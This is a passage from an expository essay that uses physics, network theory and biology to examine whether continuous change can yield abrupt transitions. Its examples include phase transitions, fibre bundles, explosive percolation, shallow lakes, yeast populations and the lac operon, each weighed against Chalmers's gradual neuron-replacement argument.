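where *a* is positive above *T*c and negative below it. When *a* is positive, the only valley is at zero. When *a* is negative, zero is a hilltop with a valley on each side, at *x* = ±√(−*a*/2). Just below *T*c these valleys are very close to zero. They are at ±0.01 when *a* is −0.0002, and at ±0.1 when *a* is −0.02. A body that follows one of them passes through every intermediate value.

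Many other transitions lack this symmetry, and *F* can then contain a cubic term. Kadanoff notes that Landau's theory predicts no critical point, and so no continuous transition, when such a term is present. An example is

*F* = *ax*² − 2*x*³ + *x*⁴.

This curve has a valley at zero for every positive *a*. When *a* falls to 1.125, a second valley begins to form at *x* = 0.75. As *a* falls further, this valley deepens and moves outwards. At *a* = 1 it is at *x* = 1 and exactly as deep as the valley at zero, with a ridge between them. For any smaller *a* it is the deeper of the two. The lowest point therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as *a* passes through 1, and no value of *a* puts a valley between 0 and 0.75.

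The ridge also explains supercooling. The valley at zero lasts until *a* reaches 0, so a cooling body can stay there long after the outer valley has become deeper, unless a disturbance carries it over the ridge. When the body warms again, it can stay in the outer valley until *a* reaches 1.125. The first vividness equation is of this type, with a second valley that appears at a distance from zero.

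Landau's curves seem to be a counterexample to Chalmers's statement that "there is no way to compound continuity into discontinuity." Every term in *F* is continuous in *a* and *x*, but the location of the lowest point can jump as *a* changes. The jump comes from choosing the lowest point, since a tiny change in the curve can make a distant valley the deepest. But the molecules of a real body keep moving, so the body has some chance of being anywhere on the curve, not just at the lowest point, and this matters when the body is finite.

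### How sharp a real transition is

Statistical mechanics derives the behaviour of large bodies from their parts. It gives each possible arrangement of the parts a probability proportional to e^(−*E*/*T*), where *E* is the arrangement's energy and *T* is the temperature in units of energy. The sum of these terms over all arrangements is the *partition function*, *Z*. For *N* Ising spins, the sum has 2^*N* terms.

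Kadanoff explains why "phase transitions cannot occur in any finite system." Each term in *Z* is positive and varies smoothly with temperature and field, so a sum of finitely many terms is also positive and smooth. The logarithm of *Z* is then smooth too, and it determines the free energy, the average magnetization and other measured averages. A strict kink or jump requires a *singularity*, a point where the free energy stops being smooth, and only an infinite sum of this type can produce one.

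Physicists once disagreed about whether the partition function could account for a sharp transition. At a 1937 meeting in memory of van der Waals, the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

The result supports Chalmers, and it holds for any finite number of molecules. But the change can still be extremely sharp, as an estimate for freezing shows. Suppose that *N* water molecules must be either all ice or all liquid. Near the freezing point *T*₀, which is 273 kelvin, the odds of liquid against ice are then

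e^(2.65 *N* (*T* − *T*₀)/*T*₀),

where 2.65 is the latent heat per molecule in units of the thermal energy at *T*₀. The average share of ice falls from 90 percent to 10 percent over about 450/*N* degrees. A gram of water has about 3 × 10²² molecules, so the range is about 10⁻²⁰ of a degree. The simulations in *Exploring different regimes in finite-size scaling of the droplet condensation-evaporation transition* (2015) support the dependence on *N*. For sufficiently large systems, the width of the transition shrank in inverse proportion to the size of the droplet that condensed or evaporated.

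Nobody could hold a gram of water inside that range, because its temperature fluctuates by about half a billionth of a degree as it exchanges heat with its surroundings. That is tens of billions of times the width of the transition. For a hundred billion molecules, as many as there are neurons in the brain in Chalmers's thought experiment, the range would be less than two parts in a hundred billion of the absolute temperature. If experience had a transition that sharp, nearly all of the change would happen within two neuron replacements.

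In the estimate, the average ice share can take every intermediate value without any sample being in an intermediate state. This is a further difficulty for the idea that continuity guarantees intermediate cases. An average of 50 percent means that the sample is entirely ice half of the time, or that half of a large collection of samples are ice. Similarly, the chance of a collapse changed smoothly along the series in the noisy version of the vividness model. A real sample is partly frozen for a time as it changes phase, but these are transitional stages in time.

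Phases are less distinct in very small samples. According to *Quantifying Molecular Properties of Hexagonal Water Clusters*, the most stable small clusters of water molecules are disordered. In simulations, a cluster of 293 molecules had a strained crystal core, while clusters of 600 and 931 had well-formed cores with somewhat disordered surfaces. *How many water molecules are needed to solvate one?* reports that clusters of 90 to 150 molecules contain a mixture of ice and disordered forms. Whether a cluster of this size is ice is partly a matter of degree.

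The best measurements of continuous transitions come from liquid helium, which becomes a superfluid, able to flow without friction, at about 2.17 kelvin. Its heat capacity has a very sharp peak at that temperature. In *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity*, Lipa, Nissen and colleagues describe measuring the heat capacity in orbit. They did this because on Earth the pressure in the liquid increases with depth, which spreads the transition over about 1.3 millionths of a degree per centimetre.

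A thinner sample would reduce this spread but could round the peak. As helium approaches the transition, its fluctuations become linked over longer distances, and the peak becomes rounded when that distance is comparable to the sample's thickness. In space, Lipa and colleagues could use a sample 3.5 centimetres across, and they found no rounding even within two billionths of a degree of the transition. In ideal conditions, they expected the transition to stay sharp to about one part in a trillion, or two trillionths of a degree.

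### The dispute over infinity

Physicists therefore explain the freezing of a finite glass of water with a theory in which only infinite systems freeze. *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022) presents the puzzle as four claims that cannot all be true: real systems have finitely many particles, real systems have phase transitions, phase transitions occur when the partition function has a singularity, and statistical mechanics describes phase transitions using that function.

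The philosopher Craig Callender rejects the claim about singularities. *Taking Thermodynamics Too Seriously* (Callender, 2001) argues that it is a mistake to take the concepts of thermodynamics too literally, including its definition of a phase transition. Thermodynamics represents boiling as an exact jump, but an extremely steep, continuous change would fit the same measurements.

Robert Batterman, another philosopher, disagrees with Callender. He thinks the infinite limit is essential to explaining phase transitions, and that the relation between thermodynamics and statistical mechanics breaks down at these transitions. One reason is *universality*. Magnets and fluids have very different parts, but near their critical points they obey the same power laws with the same exponents, and the standard explanation uses infinite systems. Ardourel and Bangu (2023), in *Finite-Size Scaling Theory*,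 describe the limit as singular, meaning that a system at the limit behaves qualitatively differently from the systems approaching it. If so, a theory of finite collections of molecules seems incomplete.

Jeremy Butterfield's *Less is Different* (2011) argues that novel behaviour is compatible with reduction to smaller parts. Fraser groups Butterfield with Callender, Tarun Menon and John Norton, who think the limit works because infinite systems share the relevant features with large finite ones. In *Infinite Idealizations*, Norton also argues that two meanings of "level" are confused. The word can contrast molecules with thermodynamic quantities, or few components with many. Ten molecules cannot freeze as a glass of water does, but this doesn't show that molecules can't explain freezing. This seems to be the right reply to anyone who thinks that because freezing requires many molecules,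 it requires something beyond molecules.

Another problem with taking the limit as a literal description is that most systems do not have a well-defined infinite limit, as Butterfield and Nazim Bouatta concede in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011).

Several people have tried to define phase transitions for finite systems. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, compare systems of increasing size and ask whether their behaviour converges on that of the infinite system. If it does, a large enough system has an "incipient singularity", which in practice is indistinguishable from a real one. *Straight way to Thermo-Statistics, Phase Transitions, Second Law of Thermodynamics* goes further and maintains that transitions exist "clearly and sharply" in small systems. It fixes the energy of a system instead of its temperature and looks for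 a characteristic shape in the curve of entropy, a measure of disorder, against energy. This shape gives an exact criterion for a transition without requiring a jump.

Ardourel and Bangu doubt that finite systems can settle the dispute, because finite-size scaling theory still relies on infinite ones. The theory predicts how much a sample's finite size rounds and shifts the peaks at a continuous transition, and some philosophers have used it to argue that finite explanations are enough. But physicists start the calculation from a result for an infinite system and later extrapolate from finite samples back to an infinite one.

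This is a good point about how physicists calculate and explain, but it doesn't make the average magnetization of a particular piece of iron discontinuous. The disagreement is mostly about what an explanation needs, and it has continued. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026) still cites Menon and Callender's work on phase transitions. If the mathematics of finite systems is right, Chalmers can accept everything about freezing and magnets and keep his claim about fundamental laws. The intermediate cases he expects are harder to establish, because the quantity that stays continuous may be only an average.

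## A rope cut fibre by fibre and a network losing its links

A change in temperature affects all the molecules in a glass of water together, whereas neuron replacement changes a brain one part at a time. Ropes and networks are closer to the thought experiment because someone can remove their fibres or links one by one and see what happens to the rest.

Aides uses the example of a rope to argue against Chalmers's claim that continuity cannot add up to discontinuity. A vase hangs from the rope, and somebody cuts the rope one fibre, or even one molecule, at a time. However small the cuts are, at some point the rope fails between one cut and the next, and the vase crashes to the ground.

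Aides also mentions the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is above a threshold. Frequency varies continuously, but an electron either leaves or stays. This example differs from the rope. As the frequency rises above the threshold, the maximum energy of an escaping electron grows smoothly from zero, and the average number of escaping electrons also grows smoothly. Only the individual escape is all-or-nothing, and its probability changes with frequency. If consciousness worked like this, neighbouring systems in Chalmers's series would have almost the same chance of being conscious. The vase falls for a different reason, which involves the effect of each broken fibre on the others.

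### Why the rope gives way

In 1926 the textile engineer F. T. Peirce introduced a model of the strength of cotton yarn that physicists now use for many kinds of breakdown. *Cooperative dynamics in the Fiber Bundle Model* (Chakrabarti, Biswas and Pradhan, 2020) describes it as many parallel fibres between two rigid bars, with a load hanging from the lower bar. The fibres are equally stiff but differ in strength. Because the bars are rigid, the intact fibres share the load equally, and when one breaks, the others take over its share.

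Suppose the strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If each holding fibre bears a load *x*, the fibres weaker than *x* have snapped and a fraction 1 − *x* still hold. The load per original fibre is then *x*(1 − *x*). When this load is 0.16, *x* is 0.2 and 80 percent of the fibres hold.

Now somebody starts cutting fibres at random. Let *r* be the fraction of the original fibres picked for cutting, including any that had already snapped. Of the remaining 1 − *r*, a fraction 1 − *x* hold, so

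load = *x*(1 − *r*)(1 − *x*).

The vase weighs the same throughout, so the left-hand side stays at 0.16, and *x* has to rise as *r* does.

| Fraction cut, *r* | Load on each holding fibre, *x* | Fraction of originals still holding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| above 0.36 | no solution | 0 |

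The product *x*(1 − *x*) has a maximum of ¼ at *x* = ½, so the uncut fibres can support at most (1 − *r*)/4. This limit falls to 0.16 when *r* reaches 0.36. At that point 32 percent of the original fibres still hold, and the next cut breaks the rest. Cutting that next fibre one molecule at a time would make no difference, because the bundle has no settled state in which fewer than 32 percent hold the vase.

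When a single fibre breaks in a bundle of *N* original fibres, its load *x* passes to the *N*(1 − *r*)(1 − *x*) that still hold, so each of them bears slightly more. There are *N*(1 − *r*) uncut fibres per unit of strength, so the extra load snaps *x*/(1 − *x*) further fibres on average. At the start this ratio is 0.25, so each break leads to a quarter of another, then a sixteenth, and so on, for a total of 1.33 broken fibres including the first. When *r* is 0.35, the ratio is 0.78 and the total is 4.5. At *x* = ½ the ratio is 1, so each break causes another and the chain doesn't stop.

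This is mathematically the same fold bifurcation as in the vividness model, and the collapse can be slow for the same reason. Chakrabarti and colleagues give a formula for how many rounds of breaking an uncut bundle goes through when its load is slightly over the limit of ¼. The formula gives about 160 rounds for an excess of 0.0001 and about 1,600 for an excess of 0.000001.

The rope weakens a good deal before it fails, as vividness did in Sebastián and Martínez's equation, but how much it weakens depends on the strengths of its fibres. If the number of fibres at each strength rises in proportion to that strength, an uncut bundle collapses with two-thirds of its fibres still holding. According to *Failure properties of loaded fiber bundles having a lower cutoff*, a bundle with no very weak fibres can collapse as soon as the first one breaks. If strengths are spread evenly between some minimum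 and 1, the count above shows that the minimum must be at least ½ for this to happen.

Yağan (2015), in *Robustness of power systems under a democratic fiber bundle-like model*, gives an even cleaner example. He modelled a power grid whose lines can carry different amounts of power, removed a fraction of the lines at random, and shared their load equally among the rest. The final breakdown is always a jump, and in some grids no other line fails before it. In the simplest case, the lines are identical and each can carry 1.5 times its normal load. Removing up to a third of them causes no further failures, and the grid still delivers full power. If slightly more are removed, every remaining line fails. A critic who wants to argue that experience could vanish without fading first would do better with a model like this than with the vividness equation.

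All these collapses depend on the load being shared. Suppose instead that each fibre holds its own small weight of 0.16 and no load passes between fibres. Then 84 percent of the fibres hold at first, and random cutting reduces this to 0.84(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.36, where the shared load would fall, 54 percent of the weights are still hanging, and these fall one by one as cutting continues. Each fibre still either snaps or holds, but one fibre is a negligible part of a large bundle.

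This is a problem for Aides's analogy. If someone replaced each fibre with a steel wire bearing exactly the same load, the vase would stay in place even after the whole rope had been replaced. Each chip in Chalmers's series similarly takes over the signalling of the neuron it replaces, so the remaining neurons have no extra signalling to do. For experience to vanish suddenly, as the vase falls, it would have to depend on something else that neurons jointly support and chips do not, and each remaining neuron would have to support more of it as their number fell. Nothing rules this out, but the analogy gives no reason to believe it.

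### A network that thins out

A network can also lose its parts at random, but it collapses much more gently. Take a very large number of nodes, such as towns, and join random pairs with links, such as roads. Let *c* be the average number of links per node and *S* the fraction of nodes in the largest connected cluster, where a path of links connects any two nodes.

A node lies outside the largest cluster if none of its links leads into it. The number of its links that do lead there is cS on average and follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that there are none is e^(−*cS*). This chance must equal the fraction of nodes outside, 1 − *S*, which gives

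*S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*).

When *c*, the average number of links per node, is 2, the largest cluster contains about 80 percent of the nodes. That share falls to 58 percent when *c* is 1.5, 18 percent when *c* is 1.1, and 2 percent when *c* is 1.01. At *c* = 1, the cluster's share of a very large network is zero. Somebody who follows links outward from a node finds about *c* new links at each node they reach, so if *c* is below 1, they soon run out of new links.

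So the network has a sharp threshold without a jump. *S* falls continuously, and just above the threshold it is close to 2(*c* − 1). (As with freezing, the threshold is perfectly sharp only for an infinite network.) A network with a million nodes and a million links has a *c* of 2, and reaching the threshold means removing half the links. Each removal may cut some nodes off, but it doesn't strain the remaining links or make them more likely to fail.

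### The explosion that was not a jump

Physicists call the appearance of a large connected cluster *percolation*. They usually study it by adding links instead of removing them, but if the links are chosen at random, both methods give the same cluster sizes for a given number of links. In 2000 the computer scientist Dimitris Achlioptas asked what would happen if somebody drew two possible links at each step and chose which one to add. One way to choose is the *product rule*, which is to multiply the sizes of the two clusters that each link would join and add the link with the smaller product. This slows the growth of large clusters, so many medium-sized ones accumulate.

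In 2009 Achlioptas, Raissa D'Souza and Joel Spencer reported in *Science* that the largest cluster then appears in a jump, which became known as *explosive percolation*. They based this on simulations, which they called "conclusive". *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous* (Riordan and Warnke, 2011) says the simulations suggested that in a network of *n* nodes, the largest cluster grows from at most √*n* nodes to at least half of them with the addition of at most 2*n*^(2/3) links. In a network of a million nodes, the cluster would grow from 1,000 nodes to 500,000 within 20,000 links. As networks get larger, the number of links needed becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n*, as it would for a real jump.

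The following year, da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010), in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, studied a similar rule that favours small clusters even more strongly. In their simulation of 2 billion nodes, *S* still appeared to jump on an ordinary graph. But they calculated that *S* grows from zero roughly as δ^(1/18), where δ is the number of links per node added since the threshold. For ordinary random links, *S* grows in proportion to δ. The exponent 1/18 makes the curve very steep at the start. They estimated that even in a network of 10¹⁸ nodes, a single link past the threshold would produce a cluster containing about a tenth of all nodes.

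Riordan and Warnke objected that this analysis assumed a continuous transition from the outset. They proved continuity for the product rule and for every other rule that chooses among links between a fixed number of random nodes. For a jump to occur, a fixed share of all nodes would have to be in clusters that were already large just before it, though each was still a negligible part of the network. Such clusters soon merge into a giant one under any such rule, because random draws keep hitting several of them at once. Yet some of the clusters in any size range always remain until the threshold. If a fixed share of nodes passed through one size range after another, the remaining clusters would eventually contain more nodes than the whole network. So large clusters cannot hold a fixed share of the nodes just before the threshold, and the giant cluster has to start small.

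The proof doesn't cover every way of adding links. *Explosive Phenomena in Complex Networks* (2019) describes models in which jumps occur arbitrarily soon after the first threshold. *Discontinuous transition in explosive percolation via local suppression* (2025) reports a jump under a rule that suppresses growth locally.

People who cite abrupt changes in nature should be careful with graphs, since specialists mistook this continuous transition for an abrupt one even with enormous simulations. But the result doesn't help Chalmers much either. For a hundred billion nodes, as many as the neurons in his example, da Costa and colleagues' rough formula gives a cluster of about a quarter of the network just one link past the threshold. Continuity implies that the cluster can be a smaller share of the network past the threshold, but this happens only in far larger networks. Nobody can add half a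 link to get a smaller cluster, whereas Chalmers could at least propose replacing half a neuron.

### Networks that bring each other down

The transition becomes abrupt again if failures in a network cause more failures. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues considered two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node has one partner in the other network, and it works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest cluster of its own network. When some power stations lose their connection, their computers shut down. This disconnects other computers, which shuts down more power stations.

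For two random networks with the same *c*, their equations reduce to

*S* = (1 − e^(−*cS*))²,

where *S* is the fraction of nodes that still work. The only difference from the single network is the square, which is there because a node now has to be connected in both networks.

| Links per node, *c* | One network | Two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 2.6 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
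| 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 2.4554 | 0.89 | 0.51 (on the point of collapse) |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 0 |

The pair collapses when about 51 percent of the nodes still work, at a value of *c* that would leave a single network almost intact. No small working cluster can remain, because the right-hand side of the equation is a square. If 1 percent of the nodes work and *c* is 2.5, for example, the right-hand side is only 0.06 percent, so most of that 1 percent would fail at the next stage, and then most of what was left.

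Physicists have since built such a system from superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. In *Interdependent Superconducting Networks* (2022), Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues made two grids of indium oxide, separated by a film that conducts heat but not electricity. The segments of each grid differ slightly and stop superconducting at different temperatures, so gentle warming affects only a few at a time. A segment that has stopped superconducting gives off heat when a current flows through it, and this heat can make the segment above or below it stop superconducting too. When the team ran a current through one grid alone, its resistance changed continuously, with no hysteresis. When they ran a large enough current through both, the resistance of the two grids jumped at the same time, with clear hysteresis.

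Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues (2024), in *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems*, recorded the grids' resistance during the jump. They set the current just past the threshold at which the grids become superconducting. The resistance barely changed for up to thousands of seconds, then dropped to zero. While it was nearly constant, each segment that switched caused one more to switch on average, which is also the ratio at which the rope breaks. Small grids produced too little heat to sustain this chain of switching, so their transition stayed continuous.

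Sallem, Yadid and colleagues (2025), in *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems*, found the same jump without a second grid, when the current through a single grid was high enough for its segments to heat one another. They then compared a grid on glass with one on silicon, which carries heat away much better. At 1 microampere both grids changed continuously. At 100 only the grid on glass jumped, and at 170 both did. This is the most direct evidence that heat causes the jump, because the comparison varies how much heat stays near the grid. Most of these experiments come from one group at Bar-Ilan University, whose members also helped develop the theory, so results from other laboratories would strengthen the case.

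For a network to collapse suddenly, failures must also spread far enough. In *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (2026), each node of a simulated network depends on one other node within a certain distance. The network breaks down continuously if that distance is short, and abruptly once it reaches 8. Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026) simulated superconducting grids in *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* and found a continuous change when heat stayed close to its source and an abrupt one when it travelled further. In such networks, a failure that affects only its immediate surroundings mostly hits nodes that have already failed.

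A rope behaves differently if its fibres stand in a single row and a broken fibre passes its load only to its neighbours. *Critical behaviour of mixed random fibers, fibers on a chain* reports that a very large bundle of this kind has no finite critical load. This means that even a very light load per fibre would break a wide enough rope, because a long enough row contains a run of weak fibres somewhere, and when they snap, their entire load falls on the fibres at either end of the gap.

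## Lakes, yeast populations and gene switches

Ropes and superconducting grids collapse because each failure makes further failures more likely. Many living systems contain a similar loop, in which a state helps maintain the conditions that sustain it. If the loop is strong enough, the system is bistable, meaning that it can settle into either of two states under the same external conditions. Sebastián and Martínez had to invent an equation with this property, but biologists have measured it in yeast and bacteria, which they can grow by the million under identical conditions. Lakes are the most famous example, but also the most disputed.

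### Clear lakes and murky lakes

A shallow lake with little phosphorus is usually clear, with plants growing on the bottom. Phosphorus from sewage and farmland feeds algae, which cloud the water. The plants help keep the water clear by holding down the sediment, competing with the algae for nutrients, and giving zooplankton, the tiny animals that eat algae, a place to hide from fish. But the plants need light, so if the water gets too murky they die, and without them it gets even murkier.

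*Alternative Equilibria in Shallow Lakes* (1993) proposed that over a range of nutrient levels, a shallow lake can settle into either a clear state or a murky one. In a simplified model, murkiness equals *aP* in a lake without plants and a smaller amount, *bP*, in a lake with them, where *P* is the phosphorus concentration. Plants can't survive when murkiness exceeds *M*. A lake with plants therefore stays clear until *P* reaches *M*/*b*, while a lake without plants stays murky until *P* falls to *M*/*a*, which is lower because *a* is larger than *b*. So reducing phosphorus to the level at which the plants died doesn't bring them back.

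Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, which averages 1.5 metres deep, seems to have behaved like this. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) reports that the lake's plants disappeared in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and returned only when it was below 0.10. In the simplified calculation, these thresholds would mean that plants halve the murkiness. At 0.15 milligrams per litre, the murkiness would be three-quarters of the level that kills the plants if they were present, and one and a half times that level if they were absent.

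In 1979 water managers cut the phosphorus entering the lake from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. The algae soon declined, and chlorophyll, the green pigment researchers use to measure them, fell from peaks above 200 micrograms per litre to about 50. If only algae and the water itself had blocked the light, visibility would have been about 1.4 metres, according to the formula Ibelings and colleagues use. But it stayed below about 0.4 metres because wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring up sediment.

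Plants began to recolonize the shallowest parts of the lake some years after a string of severe winters had ended the dominance of the main alga. From 1986 to 1995 the water was clear above the plants and murky in the deeper parts. An average for the whole lake would have misleadingly indicated moderately clear water. Commercial fishing then reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare, zebra mussels returned and filtered the water, and by 1996 the whole lake was clear.

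This history is well documented, but it isn't an experiment. Ibelings and colleagues estimated the plant cover of the 1960s from counts of the birds that eat the plants, and they acknowledge that field data alone can't formally establish the causes. The plants may also have been slow to return because they first had to build up a stock of seeds and spores in the sediment. A lake that is still responding to an earlier change in phosphorus can look like a lake with two settled states. To tell the difference, somebody would have to hold the phosphorus between the two thresholds for many years and see whether the lake cleared.

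Ecologists have also deliberately pushed a lake towards a new state. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues describe adding largemouth bass to a lake dominated by small fish. They left a nearby bass-dominated lake undisturbed for comparison. They expected the added bass to eat the small fish or frighten them into the shallows, which would allow larger zooplankton to multiply and graze more heavily on the algae.

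The lake had 39 adult bass at the start, and the team added 12 in 2008 and 30 in 2009. The adults bred, and by late August 2009 there were about 1,280 young bass, which began to eat fish as they grew. A year later, small fish were about as scarce as in the comparison lake. Meanwhile, chlorophyll levels had begun to fluctuate widely and to recover slowly from small disturbances. These signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete. They didn't appear in the comparison lake, which had the same weather.

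The experiment shows that a modest push can reorganize a whole lake, but it doesn't show that the lake was bistable. The team didn't remove the bass to see whether the old food web would return, and they don't know which mechanism produced the shift. The food web was already changing when the signs appeared, so the signs were more an early detection of the shift than a forecast.

### Yeast cells that feed one another

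Yeast allows a much stricter test. Budding yeast breaks down sucrose outside its cells, so each cell also feeds on sugar that its neighbours have released. A sparse population therefore grows slowly. Growth per cell is about 40 percent faster at intermediate densities, then slows as the cells crowd together and compete for food.

In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) used this to build a population that could collapse. Every day they moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh sucrose solution and discarded the rest. The control parameter was the dilution factor. At a factor of 750, they kept one cell in 750, so the remaining cells had to multiply 750-fold by the next day to maintain the population.

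| Dilution factor | Doublings needed per day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.0 | every population survived |
| 500 to 1,600 | 9.0 to 10.6 | dense populations survived and sparse ones died out |
| above 1,600 | more than 10.6 | every population died out |

In the middle range, the team started cultures at many different densities and followed them for several days. Populations that started above a critical density settled at a stable one, and those that started below it died out. Near the critical density, some survived and others didn't. As the dilution factor rose, the stable density fell and the critical density rose until the two met, after which every population died out. This is the same fold bifurcation as in the vividness model, but Dai and colleagues located both the settled state and the tipping point by experiment.

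They also tested whether the populations could survive a disturbance by adding 30 grams of salt per litre for one day. Populations at low dilution factors recovered. Those at higher dilution factors, which had settled closer to the critical density, fell below it and died out, although the dilution factor had not changed.

The yeast population declined considerably before it collapsed, as happens in the vividness model. Close to the threshold, the standard deviation of the density had more than doubled and its ratio to the average density had more than quadrupled, which implies that the average density had fallen by very roughly half.

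### Why recovery slows near a threshold

Small disturbances shrink at a settled state and grow at a tipping point. At a fold bifurcation, where the settled state and the tipping point meet, a very small disturbance neither grows nor shrinks at first. The system therefore recovers more and more slowly as it approaches the bifurcation, which scientists call *critical slowing down*.

In the vividness equation, a small disturbance to the upper state shrinks to 37 percent of its size in 0.5 time units when *L* is 0, 4.2 when *L* is −0.24, and 49 when *L* is −0.2499. Over the same range, vividness falls only from 1 to about 0.71, so recovery time can be a better indicator of the approaching collapse.

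Nobody has to disturb the system to see this, because chance disturbances occur all the time. Suppose that each day a population keeps a fraction *a* of yesterday's deviation from its usual density and receives a new random shock. If the shocks have variance *σ*², the deviations have variance

*σ*²/(1 − *a*²).

When recovery slows, *a* increases, so each day's deviation resembles the previous day's more closely and the shocks accumulate. If the recovery time rises from two days to seven, *a* rises from 0.61 to 0.87, and the typical deviation grows by about 60 percent even though the shocks are no bigger.

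Dai and colleagues looked for both effects in at least 46 populations at each dilution factor. The time over which deviations stayed correlated rose from less than two days to more than a week, and the standard deviation more than doubled. Another proposed warning sign, increasingly lopsided fluctuations, didn't appear. In later yeast experiments, the fluctuations grew larger and lasted longer whether researchers raised the death rate or reduced the nutrients.

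Slow recovery is a sign that a settled state is losing its stability, but a state can lose stability without a jump. In the gentler vividness equation, where *H* = √*L*, recovery also slows without limit as *L* approaches zero. Dai and colleagues cite a population of water fleas in a deteriorating environment. Researchers had found warning signs in it, but the population probably went through a type of bifurcation that involves no sudden collapse.

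A system can also change abruptly without warning. Carpenter and colleagues list several reasons the signs can be missed, such as large measurement errors or a condition that changes too fast. They avoided these problems in their experiment by changing the lake slowly and measuring chlorophyll every five minutes.

Ordinary monitoring data have given much poorer results. In 2023, ecologists tested many warning methods on plankton records from nine lakes. Only four records had the features they expected of a shift between two stable states. The best type of method, which combined several records, classified 59 percent of cases correctly with monthly data and 71 percent with yearly data. One machine-learning method detected about 92 percent of the transitions in monthly data, but it also gave false alarms for about 80 percent of the records without a transition.

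*Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment* (2025) describes a collapse in which only one of three statistical indicators gave a possible warning, about one generation before the decline. Changes in the animals' behaviour had appeared about twice as early. So the theory of slowing recovery is sound and has worked in controlled experiments, but it isn't yet a reliable way to predict a collapse.

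### A gene switch in single bacteria

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, but usually doesn't make the proteins it needs to do so when no lactose is around. The genes for these proteins form a group called the *lac operon*. A repressor protein keeps these genes off by binding to the DNA next to them. One of the genes codes for a permease, a protein that brings lactose and similar molecules into the cell.

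Experimenters often use TMG, an artificial relative of lactose that the cell can't digest. Inside the cell, TMG disables the repressor, so the cell makes more permease, which brings in more TMG. In 1957 Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner found that this loop makes each cell switch fully on or stay off. *Tunable recombinant protein expression in E. coli* explains that adding more inducer changes the number of cells that are on, which makes the population as a whole appear to respond gradually.

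In *Multistability in the lactose utilization network of Escherichia coli* (2004), Ozbudak, Thattai and colleagues measured the switch in single cells. They inserted a gene for green fluorescent protein controlled by the same DNA sequence as the lac genes, so a cell glowed when its lac genes were active. They started some cultures with every cell off and others with every cell on, grew them for 20 hours at fixed TMG levels, and photographed about 1,000 cells from each.

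Without glucose, cells that were initially off turned on only when the TMG concentration exceeded 30 micromolar, while cells that were initially on turned off only when it dropped below 3 micromolar. Between these levels, a cell's state depended on its history. At 18 micromolar, a culture that was initially off contained both dark cells and cells over a hundred times as bright. Near each threshold, random events inside the cells made a growing number of them switch. *Monitoring single-cell gene regulation under dynamically controllable conditions* describes the current consensus that a cell needs a large enough random burst of lac activity to turn on.

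Ozbudak and colleagues then removed the jump while leaving the loop in place. They gave the bacteria small rings of DNA with extra binding sites for the repressor, which left less of it to act on the lac genes. In normal cells, full activity is about 170 times the activity under full repression. With about four rings per cell this ratio was 50, and the cells still jumped. With about 25 rings it was 5, and each cell's brightness rose smoothly with TMG. Their theory put the boundary between jumps and smooth change at a ratio of 9.

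A short calculation shows where the 9 comes from. Let *x* be the amount of TMG inside the cell, in suitable units, and *ρ* the ratio of full to fully repressed activity. If TMG leaves a share 1/(1 + *x*²) of the repressor active, the cell makes permease at

(1 + *x*²)/(*ρ* + *x*²)

of its maximum rate. Let *s* be the amount of TMG the cell would hold if it made permease at the maximum rate. In a settled state *x* equals *s* times this fraction, so

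*s* = *x*(*ρ* + *x*²)/(1 + *x*²).

When *ρ* is below 9, *s* rises steadily with *x*, so each value of *s* has one settled state and the cell responds continuously. Above 9, *s* rises, falls and rises again as *x* increases, so some values of *s* have three solutions: a low settled state, a high one, and a tipping point between them.

For *ρ* = 170, cells switch on when *s* rises to about 85 and off when it falls to about 26. Ozbudak and colleagues found that TMG uptake rises roughly as the 0.6 power of the external TMG concentration, so these values correspond to about a sevenfold difference in concentration between switching on and switching off. They measured a tenfold difference, which is fairly close for such a simple model.

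The smooth response was still steep. Doubling the TMG concentration raised the cells from 10 to 90 percent of full activity, whereas the same rise on the simplest kind of binding curve takes an 81-fold increase. So a self-reinforcing loop can produce either a jump or a steep but smooth change, depending on its strength. A critic of Chalmers who finds such a loop in the brain would also have to show that it is strong enough to produce a jump.

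Ozbudak and colleagues write that the jump is like evaporation and that its replacement by a smooth response is like passing a critical point. Kardar (2013), in a commentary also titled *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, remarks that people outside physics often call phase transitions tipping points or bifurcations.

The switch may matter less in nature than in biologists' experiments. *Bistability of the lac operon during growth of Escherichia coli on lactose* (2007) notes that experiments had shown bistability with TMG but not during growth on lactose alone, and had given conflicting results for lactose mixed with glucose. The single-cell experiments in *Growth rate controls the sensitivity of gene regulatory circuits* (2025) used such a mixture. In most conditions, once a cell had switched on, it and its descendants stayed on.

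### How averaging hides a jump

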